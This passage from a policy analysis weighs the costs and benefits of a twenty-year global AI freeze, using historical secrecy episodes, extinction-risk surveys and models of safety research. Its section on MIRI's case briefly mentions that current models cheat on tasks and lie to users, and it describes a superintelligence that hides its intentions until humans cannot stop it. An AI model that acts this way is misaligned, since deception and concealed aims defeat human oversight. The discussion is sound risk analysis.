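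These large effects carry over only in part. Under a worldwide freeze, newer methods would not exist, rather than being published by foreign laboratories where others could not read them, and the estimate of *s* already counts that loss. But Iaria and colleagues also found that losing access to the most-cited 1 percent of papers hurt scientists at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent. A review body could therefore do a lot of harm by wrongly withholding very few papers, if those papers would have been among the most cited.

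The wartime patent programme is legally closer to a freeze. The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, with penalties of up to two years in prison, and cancelled most of them together in late 1945. Inventions filed in 1940 therefore usually stayed secret for years, while those filed in 1945 stayed secret for months. Secret patents covered more important inventions than average, so Gross compared early secret filings with late ones, measuring each against ordinary patents of the same type and year.

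Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such effect among contractors, who could get permission to share secret work with suppliers. Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts accounted for most of this effect. Under a freeze, a large company with its own compliance office would probably cope with the rules much better than a six-person university group.

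Gross's evidence also helps the freeze's supporters. New technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended, and NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) reports a sharp jump in their use from 1945. The secrecy orders therefore seem to have kept the technology hidden. The freeze is meant to slow follow-on research on AI training, although the same effect is harmful in medicine.

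Researchers can also lose access when information is available but expensive to use. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome. Anyone could look at it, but firms had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any product based on it. These terms applied to each gene until the publicly funded Human Genome Project had sequenced it too, which took at most two years. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that had been under these terms. By 2009 they averaged 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and 3 percent had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

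Some of that gap might exist because Celera's genes were less interesting. Williams therefore also looked at what happened to each gene after the restriction ended, and compared genes that Celera had controlled for longer and shorter periods. From these tests, Williams estimated a loss of 20 to 30 percent. The estimate doesn't account for competition from Celera, which may have sped up the public project.

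In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found, by contrast, that gene patents had no important effect on later research. One possible explanation is that few patent owners pursued people who studied the patented genes, whereas Celera's customers had to sign a contract. If so, having to ask permission does much more damage than a restriction that is rarely enforced.

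The best evidence on access to research tools comes from laboratory mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and placed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999, it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to drop most of those conditions. Researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

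*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), a draft of the study, compares papers describing 130 of these mice with papers describing about 2,000 mice that the agreements did not cover. Citations to the first group rose by 30 percent relative to the second, with a rise of 22 percent in the first few years and 43 percent later. Citations rose by 38 percent among scientists who had not previously cited a given mouse and by 13 percent among those who had, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The published version (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) adds that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

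A 30 percent rise when restrictions end implies that the restrictions had been suppressing about 23 percent of the work (0.3 / 1.3). The next table gives the four results as reductions of this kind. The comparison is rough because the patent figure is a fall in the chance of any later citation, and the wartime figure is a fall in scientists' own output.

| Episode | Estimated loss | Closest part of a freeze |
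|---|---|---|
| First World War, American biochemists | 33 percent | Losing new general methods |
| Wartime patents, firms without contracts | 13 percent | The ban on publishing |
| Celera's genes | 20 to 30 percent | Permission to use controlled research |
| Engineered mice | 23 percent | Limits on sharing code and models |

### Open science beside secret science

Defenders of publication control can reply that physics and biology stayed open although parts of both were secret or forbidden. Under the American "born secret" rule, atomic information is secret by default from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen working alone. Physicists still built one of the most open cultures in science. Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

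Biologists have limited dangerous work while still sharing the rest of their research unusually freely. They accepted limits on some gene-splicing experiments in 1975, and in 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed that laboratories should post new sequences online within 24 hours.

Secrecy can also be rare in practice. In the decade to 2015, the American patent office issued 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. During the war, the rate was about one in 25.

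The reply is strong, but efficiency research is harder to restrict than bomb design. Anyone who trains a large model has to make choices about efficiency, whereas most physicists never need to know how a warhead works. Far more people also know the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They accept that this makes banning research a challenge.

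Enforcement in the United States would also raise a constitutional question. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech. An American researcher charged with posting an algorithm would have good reason to ask the Court to settle the question. Until it did, nobody would know how much of paragraph 4 applied in the United States, which has the largest AI companies.

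### An estimate for applied science

The loss of openness can go into the existing formula. Let *q* be the share of permitted applied results that officials withhold or delay for years, and *f* the share of later work lost for each result they restrict. The share of applied progress that the freeze destroys rises from *s* to

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q × f).

For *q*, the low case uses the wartime rate of one patent application in 25. The high case assumes that every applied AI paper goes to review and that officials restrict 40 percent of them, which is about the highest share of evaluated applications that wartime reviewers ordered secret. The central value is a guess. The values of *f* come from the four episodes.

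The last column applies the result to the middle view of medicine, in which applied research accounts for about 56 million of the 93 million postponed deaths at stake. It starts from the value of *s* used for medicine, 0.5.

| Case | q | f | Further loss of applied progress | s, starting from 0.35 | Additional deaths in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 percent | 13 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.35 | 0.1 million |
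| Central | 15 percent | 25 percent | 3.8 percent | 0.37 | 1.0 million |
| High | 40 percent | 33 percent | 13 percent | 0.44 | 3.7 million |

A million deaths is terrible, but it is small compared with the 65 million already in the spillover case for medicine, and the change in *s* is well within its earlier range of 0.15 to 0.70. Some of those deaths may be counted twice, since the estimate of avoidance already includes researchers who avoid a field because they fear publication rules. But most of the restrictions in the four episodes lasted only a few years. Withholding a result for twenty years could do more harm than *f* implies, because researchers would also miss everything that others would have built on it.

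### Reproducibility

Reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat a study and get the same result, needs a separate estimate because a freeze would help it in some ways and harm it in others. Most obviously, replication would stay expensive. But only some efficiency gains make it cheaper to repeat a study exactly, such as cheaper chips and software that runs the same calculations faster. A researcher can't use a better learning algorithm to rerun the original training, because it produces a different model.

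The nanochat project matched GPT-2 for a 600th of the cost. Cheaper hardware and better-tuned software account for only a factor of about 15, so repeating the original GPT-2 training would cost about $2,900. Someone who only needed a model of the same ability, for example to test whether a finding about GPT-2 held for similar models, could train nanochat for $73.

A 15-fold fall in cost over seven years is a fall of about a third each year. If that continued without a freeze, a study that costs $50,000 to repeat today would cost about $3,300 in seven years, and a laboratory could repeat 15 such studies for what one costs now. Under a freeze, the cost would stay near $50,000 unless competition cut the price of existing chips. Labour costs would also be higher than without a freeze, because better AI could do more of the work of getting someone else's code to run.

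For the largest models, however, a cap on training compute would help reproducibility. Their training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than the cost of each operation has been falling. If both trends continued, repeating the newest large training run would become about 3.4 times as expensive every year, and soon only a few companies could afford to check one another's results. A cap would stop that growth and keep new models within reach of a well-funded national laboratory.

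The cap would also prevent some useful replications. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the draft allows, so nobody without special authorisation could repeat its training to test the developers' account. Replications between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the same advance approval as new research. If officials removed a training technique from the approved list, researchers could no longer repeat earlier studies in that range that used it.

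A slower field would give researchers more time to check results. Today, a replication that takes a year may be finished after most people have moved on to another model. If a model is used for two years, a one-year check can inform only the second year of use, but if hospitals kept the same model throughout a twenty-year freeze, the same check would inform its use for 19 years. It would then be worth spending far more on thorough testing.

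The draft's inspections could help a little too. Article VII allows officials to rerun declared computing jobs to confirm that operators described them truthfully. To pass the check, a developer would have to keep its code and data in working order, which many researchers fail to do. But inspectors would have to keep the results confidential, so other scientists would benefit only if governments also required developers to release the files.

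More time will not lead to more replication unless someone pays for it, since journals and universities mostly reward new findings. Governments could pay some of the AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a freeze to repeat the most influential studies in medical and scientific AI. This work would use skills the researchers already have and require few new methods.

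## How much extinction risk a freeze could remove

A freeze could be worth its costs if it made human extinction sufficiently less likely. Let P be the probability that AI causes extinction this century without a freeze, and H the chance that the freeze holds once governments have signed it. Let W be the share of the risk that the extra time would remove, and N any new risk the freeze creates. The fall in the probability of extinction is then

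P × H × W − N.

If P is 20 percent, H and W are each one half and N is 1 percent, the freeze lowers the probability of extinction by 4 percentage points. Quoting P alone would overstate the benefit fivefold. The formula leaves out the chance that governments sign at all, because an unsigned treaty has neither benefits nor costs.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earliest surveys, from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 people gave their views on the long-run effect of AI that could do most human jobs. On average, they gave an 18 percent chance that the effect would be an "existential catastrophe". The average was 24 percent among people who attended conferences on general AI, but 8 percent among the most-cited AI authors.

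*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different groups received different wordings of the question. One group estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second median should have been lower than the first, but it was twice as high. This suggests that these medians are reliable to within a factor of two at best.

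The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a nearly identical question asked of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

Forecasting tournaments try to improve on surveys by rewarding accuracy and making participants debate each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 percent among the domain experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

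More discussion didn't close the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed worked together on the question, and the concerned group ended at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Past accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Skill at three-year questions may also be a poor guide to events later this century.

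The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the institute's newest panel of experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. They gave one estimate assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

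| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5 percent |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
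| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over a tenth of people killed, by 2100 | 2 percent |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over a tenth of people killed, by 2100 | 10 percent |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a freeze because they compare slower AI with faster AI. They suggest that slow progress would avoid four-fifths of the risk. But the panel was not considering a freeze that ends after twenty years, when the danger could return. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is also far more likely than one that kills everyone.

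People at AI companies have recently given much higher estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions an OpenAI researcher's reported figure of 70 percent within three years. That figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, but the baseline for a freeze should include any milder rules governments would adopt without one. Shendruk objects that no data support such percentages and that they make a guess seem authoritative. This criticism is fair and applies equally to very low estimates.

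### Why MIRI expects disaster and sceptics don't

Yudkowsky estimates the extinction risk at above 95 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it below 0.01 percent.

MIRI's case starts from how AI is trained. Scher and colleagues explain that because training is automatic, nobody can set a model's goals by hand or say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. A model capable enough to take power might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a rival AI, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. Today's models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and the MIRI team expects much harder problems in more capable systems.

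Sceptics doubt several of these steps. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that an AI would have to want to kill us, and that AI has no wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he describes his old arguments as the kind that have well-known replies, though he remains very uncertain about the risk. One reply is that a chess program has no desires in the human sense but still chooses moves that help it win.

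Extinction would also be hard to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill them all. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why people could neither stop the disaster nor adapt to it later. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a good reason to expect some warning if AI causes harm gradually, but a weaker one in MIRI's scenario, in which a superintelligence hides its intentions until humans can't stop it.

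### Whether the freeze would hold

According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A freeze therefore needs nearly worldwide compliance for longer than most governments stay in office.

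Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. If the agreement has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 54 percent chance of lasting twenty years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 10 percent, its chance of lasting that long falls to 12 percent. An agreement that collapsed after ten years would still have provided ten years of delay, so some of the benefit would remain.

The political evidence is mixed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories acknowledge that the necessary technical and governance tools do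 not yet exist. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 percent of national security respondents thought the risk of catastrophe had already reached the limit they would accept for keeping America's lead.

The standard objection, which the Trump administration gave in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is that the United States can't pause because China won't. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. But once China has signed, the remaining question is whether each side can detect cheating by the other.

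Detection depends partly on how many groups can build advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* found that 46 percent expected this ability to stay with a few developers until 2035, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Many of those who expected it to spread thought better algorithms and chips would make advanced models cheaper. A freeze would slow those improvements, so inspectors might have fewer developers to watch than the survey suggests.

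### Whether safety research would progress

Supporters want a freeze to give researchers time to develop a theory of alignment and study existing models, which nobody understands well. It could also give governments time to build competent inspectorates and agree on rules before they face a superintelligence. Governments might be better able to do this under a freeze, since the 2026 panel gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two more large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. In the second decade, the first genetically enhanced researchers might begin to contribute, if that plan works at all.

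The main objection is that safety researchers need stronger systems to study. Scher and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability. If so, twenty years with weaker models might leave those problems largely untouched. A freeze could also restrict some safety methods themselves. Training models on human ratings, for example, began partly as alignment research but made chatbots much more useful, so an official might well have classed it as a capability gain.

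The objection is strongest for methods that researchers can only test on dangerous systems. It is weaker for research into how models work internally, because much of what happens inside today's models is still unexplained. Researchers can learn a lot from studying these models, though some kinds of failure may occur only in larger ones.

AI might speed up safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites Amodei's argument that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. During a twenty-year freeze, people could keep using those models but couldn't develop better ones.

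Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number that a regulator can rely on. Much of alignment research is deciding what to measure, and AI may help less with that. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's research tasks, for example, models had trouble identifying the important findings. If alignment research is limited mainly by judgement, faster AI progress would give human experts more proposals to assess without helping them choose. A freeze would then prevent less safety research than its critics fear.

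### What a year of safety research is worth

Gan has a model that puts these disputes into one number. In it, the danger in any month is

(danger of running today's model + danger per advance × pace of advance) × e^(−K),

where K is accumulated safety knowledge. Slowing down doesn't reduce the danger of each advance, and it exposes people for longer to the models already running. Delay therefore helps only if researchers use the time to raise K.

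Gan's example takes its main judgements from the AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The example covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would cut the chance to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regime as a one-year pause at the start and calculates that, to produce that reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

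Nobody has measured the true rate. The next table applies Gan's equation to longer pauses and less productive research, assuming a 75 percent risk if development continues at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research | One-year pause | Three-year pause | Twenty-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's rate | 40 percent | 8 percent | 3 percent |
| A tenth of that rate | 72 percent | 66 percent | 34 percent |
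| Zero | 76 percent | 77 percent | 86 percent |

If safety research is as productive as in the first row, the first three years of a freeze bring most of the benefit and the next seventeen add very little. If the research achieves nothing, waiting increases the risk, because the models already in use carry a risk of about 2.8 percent a year in this example. A decades-long freeze is clearly better than a short pause only in the middle row, where research is slow but keeps going. This is roughly what MIRI believes about alignment. But the example is based on the assumption that knowledge from early systems protects against later ones, which critics of a freeze doubt.

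Gan also examines a much shorter alternative, in which regulators promise to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay no stage of progress by more than a year. In the example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge. Developers could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted rate. At 69 percent, a workable plan is to spend a year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the usual pace, with all spare computing devoted to safety. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Customers lose this little partly because computing quadruples during the year of waiting, so research that once needed half of a developer's compute then needs an eighth. A freeze also stops chips from improving, which would slow the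 growth of computing and reduce this advantage.

### New dangers

A government that expects others to cheat on a freeze has a reason to start its own secret project. Such a project would probably have fewer outside critics than an open company, and its leaders might hide an accident to keep the project secret. It would also have fewer chips and fewer published ideas to copy. Whether the world would be safer than with several companies racing openly depends largely on how far behind the secret projects stayed.

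Lifting the freeze could cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when AI improves fastest. Developers restarting after a long halt might move through that stage even faster, leaving less time to notice a problem. A cap without a research ban would make this worse, because two decades of better algorithms could suddenly be used in much larger training runs. The ban would reduce this danger from the cap by preventing most of those algorithms from being developed. MIRI's plan for a single, monitored project at the end would reduce it further, if governments kept to the plan.

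Other threats to humanity would continue during the freeze. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Subtracting their figures for AI leaves about 3 and 0.6 percent for everything else, or 0.8 and 0.16 percent over twenty years. If better AI would have prevented a tenth of that twenty-year risk, for example by detecting new diseases sooner, the freeze would add 0.08 percentage points of risk using the experts' figures, or 0.016 using the superforecasters'.

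Even a tenth may be too high. Members of the 2026 panel attributed about 67 percent of catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid world and 30 percent in the slow one. Combined with their other answers, this implies very roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from other causes in each world. They apparently didn't expect advanced AI to make humanity much safer from other threats, perhaps because an AI that helps design vaccines can also help design pathogens.

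### Three sets of inputs

| View | P | H | W | Reduction before new risk | N | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 95 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent | 28.5 points | 1 point | 27.5 points |
| Middle | 5 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent | 0.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Sceptic | 0.4 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 0.016 points | 0.02 points | −0.004 points |

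P comes from Yudkowsky, the 2023 survey and the superforecasters. The middle figure could be too high, because the survey question included disempowerment, or too low, because AI has advanced quickly since then. If it were 10 percent, the net reduction would be 1.5 points. H and W are judgements, and W in the middle row is slightly below the value Gan's equation gives for slow research. N in the lower two rows comes mostly from other threats, while the pessimist's N also reflects the fear of a bad restart.

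On the sceptic's inputs, the freeze slightly increases the risk of extinction, because the other dangers outweigh the small AI risk it could remove. The pessimist's figure may be too high. Yudkowsky doubts that ordinary researchers would solve alignment even in a hundred years, so if human enhancement failed, W might be 10 percent and the net reduction under 4 percentage points. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard has a strong reason to want more time, but also a reason to doubt that twenty years would be enough.

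### What the research ban adds to the cap

A compute cap would provide some of this protection by itself. Banning efficiency research adds protection only by keeping the cap effective for longer, so only the protection from those extra years can justify the ban's downsides.

Those years depend on how far the compute needed to train AI with a dangerous ability exceeds the cap. If training it would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods available when the freeze starts, efficiency must improve 1,000-fold before anyone could train it within the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long such improvements would take without a ban. The middle column uses the earlier baseline, in which the pace of progress halves every five years.

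| Efficiency gain needed | Years the cap lasts, slowing progress | Years the cap lasts, steady threefold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 times | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 times | More than 20 | 8.4 |

Suppose each year of a twenty-year freeze removes the same amount of risk, and that efficiency progress would slow. If the danger is 100 times beyond the cap, as a pessimist might think, the ban accounts for 13.7 of the twenty years, which is 69 percent of the gross risk reduction, or about 20 percentage points. In the middle view, the gap is 1,000 times and the ban adds 5.2 years, contributing 0.2 of the 0.8 percentage points of gross reduction. Steady threefold progress would raise that contribution to 0.55 points. If the gap is 10,000 times or more, as a sceptic might think, the ban contributes nothing. These shares are somewhat too high if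 the early years remove more risk than the later ones, as in Gan's model.

Supporters of the ban have two good reasons to expect it to reduce the risk by more. A single discovery on the scale of the transformer could make the cap ineffective years earlier, without warning. Developers could also keep training existing large models within the draft's limits, and better methods could give those models a dangerous ability without anyone training a new one from scratch.

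But the ban could make the treaty less likely to hold. Inspectors can find large data centres much more easily than they can find banned research, and scientists who accept a limit on chips may resist a limit on what they can publish. In the middle view, the full package has a 40 percent chance of holding. If a cap alone had a 50 percent chance, it would remove 0.74 points of risk over its shorter life, and adding the ban would remove only 0.06 points more. If the cap alone had a chance above 54 percent, it would remove more risk than the full package.

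## Weighing the costs against the risk reduction

The costs of a freeze are measured in lives, life-years and dollars, while its main benefit is a lower probability of extinction. Comparing them requires finding the break-even risk reduction, which is how much the freeze must lower that probability for its benefit to equal its cost. For people alive today, the break-even reduction can be as low as a tenth of a percentage point or as high as several tens of points, depending mainly on how much longer AI would let them live.

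### The costs in one table

The table uses the middle view of medicine and growth losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 percentage points a year for the three cases. All figures include the recovery after a twenty-year freeze. Dollar figures are present values at a 3 percent discount rate.

| Loss | Narrow | Spillover | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that medicine would have postponed | 37 million | 65 million | 93 million |
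| Further deaths from limits on publishing | None | 1 million | Included above |
| Deaths from worse temperature forecasts | 30,000 | 98,000 | 300,000 |
| Life-years lost, at ten per death | 370 million | 660 million | 930 million |
| Value of those life-years | $7 trillion | $13 trillion | $18 trillion |
| Lost output | $35 trillion | $169 trillion | $609 trillion |
| Total | $42 trillion | $182 trillion | $627 trillion |

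This section values a year of life at about $42,000, about twice the value used in the estimate for medicine, so that deaths from the freeze and deaths from extinction are counted at the same rate. The calculation starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value an average life, a figure the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million is $250,000 a year, or about $42,000 when adjusted to the world's average income.

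The table leaves out energy savings and the value of climate knowledge, each well under $1 trillion. Its last column is somewhat inconsistent, since an AI that could add two points to growth would probably also do more for medicine than it does in the middle view.

### What the freeze has to achieve

The world's 8.2 billion people have about 40 years left on average, or 328 billion life-years in all. Each percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 3.28 billion life-years. In the spillover case, the freeze loses 660 million life-years, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.20 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $137 trillion.

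| What counts | Narrow | Spillover | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 0.11 points | 0.20 points | 0.28 points |
| Life-years and output | 0.31 points | 1.3 points | 4.6 points |

The middle estimate was that a freeze would reduce the risk by a net 0.7 points. That is enough to justify a freeze in all three cases if only life-years count, but only in the narrow case if output counts too. The pessimist's estimate of 27.5 points is enough in every case, whether or not output counts. On the sceptic's estimate, a freeze would slightly raise the risk, so it would not be justified in any of the cases.

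These figures need two corrections. First, the losses assume that humanity survives, so an analyst should multiply them by 1 − P, the chance that it survives without a freeze. This changes little if P is 5 percent, but if P is 95 percent it cuts the spillover break-even from 1.3 points to 0.07. Second, if the catastrophe would come in ten years rather than now, discounting raises the monetary break-evens by about a third.

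The cost of a freeze is defensible by the standards of other risks. In the spillover case, the world would lose about 5 percent of its output over the twenty years of the freeze. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Jones notes, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Across millions of simulations with different inputs, optimal spending to reduce AI risk in his model averages 8.1 percent of output a year, even with no weight on future generations. But in a third of the simulations, the optimal amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending would do little to reduce it. A freeze also has to be compared with cheaper ways to reduce the risk by the same amount.

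The research ban should be assessed separately from the compute cap. If efficiency progress would have slowed anyway, the ban causes about 17 percent of the loss in effective compute and reduces risk by 0.2 points. If it is also assigned 17 percent of the spillover cost, it must reduce risk by 0.03 points to break even in life-years and by 0.23 points to break even in money. With steady threefold progress, the ban reduces risk by 0.55 points and needs 0.08 and 0.55 points to break even. So on middle assumptions, the ban saves many more life-years than it loses and roughly breaks even in money. If it also made the treaty less likely to hold, so that it reduced risk by only 0.06 points, its monetary cost would far exceed its benefit.

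### If success would bring much longer lives

All of this assumes that AI adds about ten years to each life it saves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

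In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never builds it. Without it, people have 40 years left. With it, everyone dies at once with probability x, and otherwise lives another 1,400 years. Launching gives a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so launching is the better choice at any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

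The 97 percent figure applies to a permanent ban. A twenty-year freeze costs much less, because many people would live to see the end of it. Suppose the freeze removes all AI risk, and people have a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The share of people who survive the freeze is e^(−20/40), or 61 percent. The other 39 percent die waiting.
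2. During the freeze, people live an average of 40 × 0.39, or 15.7 years.
3. Survivors then get 1,400 more years. Averaged over everyone, that is 849 years, for a total of 865.
4. An immediate launch gives (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which equals 865 when x is 38 percent.

If success brings 60 years instead of 1,400, waiting gives 15.7 + 36.4 = 52.1 years, and the break-even is 13 percent. The steps reduce to a short formula. With B as the years of life after success,

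break-even risk = share who die waiting × (1 − 40 / B).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year freeze, all risk removed | 38 percent | 13 percent |
| Five-year freeze | 11 percent | 4 percent |
| Fifty-year freeze | 69 percent | 24 percent |
| Freeze removes only half the risk | 55 percent | 19 percent |
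| Life after success is twice as good | 39 percent | 26 percent |
| Future years discounted at 3 percent | 29 percent | 10 percent |
| Realistic number of deaths during the freeze | 14 percent | 5 percent |

The last row makes the biggest difference for a freeze of this length. Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies 205 million deaths in the first year, when only about 62 million people die each year. At the real rate, about 15 percent of people would die during the freeze, rather than 39 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and expects 1,400 years of life would therefore reject the freeze using Bostrom's rate but accept it using the real one. For the 60-year column, the last row assumes that success adds 20 years to each remaining life.

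The first row stays the same if the launch comes later in both scenarios. If superintelligence would arrive in ten years without a freeze and in thirty with one, the first ten years are the same either way, and because the death rate is constant, the figure for people still alive after that is again 38 percent.

The break-even depends a good deal on age. It is 86 percent for a person who expects to live ten more years and 27 percent for someone with sixty years left. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor also have less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives them extra weight should favour launching sooner.

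### How long to wait

Governments could also choose the length of the delay. In a second version of the model, the risk starts at p and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m be the yearly death rate now, n the death rate after success and ρ the discount rate. The best delay is

(1 / r) × ln[p × (m + ρ + r) / (m − n)],

or zero if that is negative. The table gives the result in years, first without discounting and then with a 3 percent discount rate.

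| Initial risk | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 20 percent | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
| 50 percent | 0 / 29 | 9.4 / 11 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| 80 percent | 14 / 76 | 14 / 16 | 4.6 / 4.6 |

As in Gan's model, a delay of decades is best only when safety research is slow but still useful. In this model, the initial risk must also be high. Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that success would bring, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after success is much better than life today, discounting can instead favour a shorter wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

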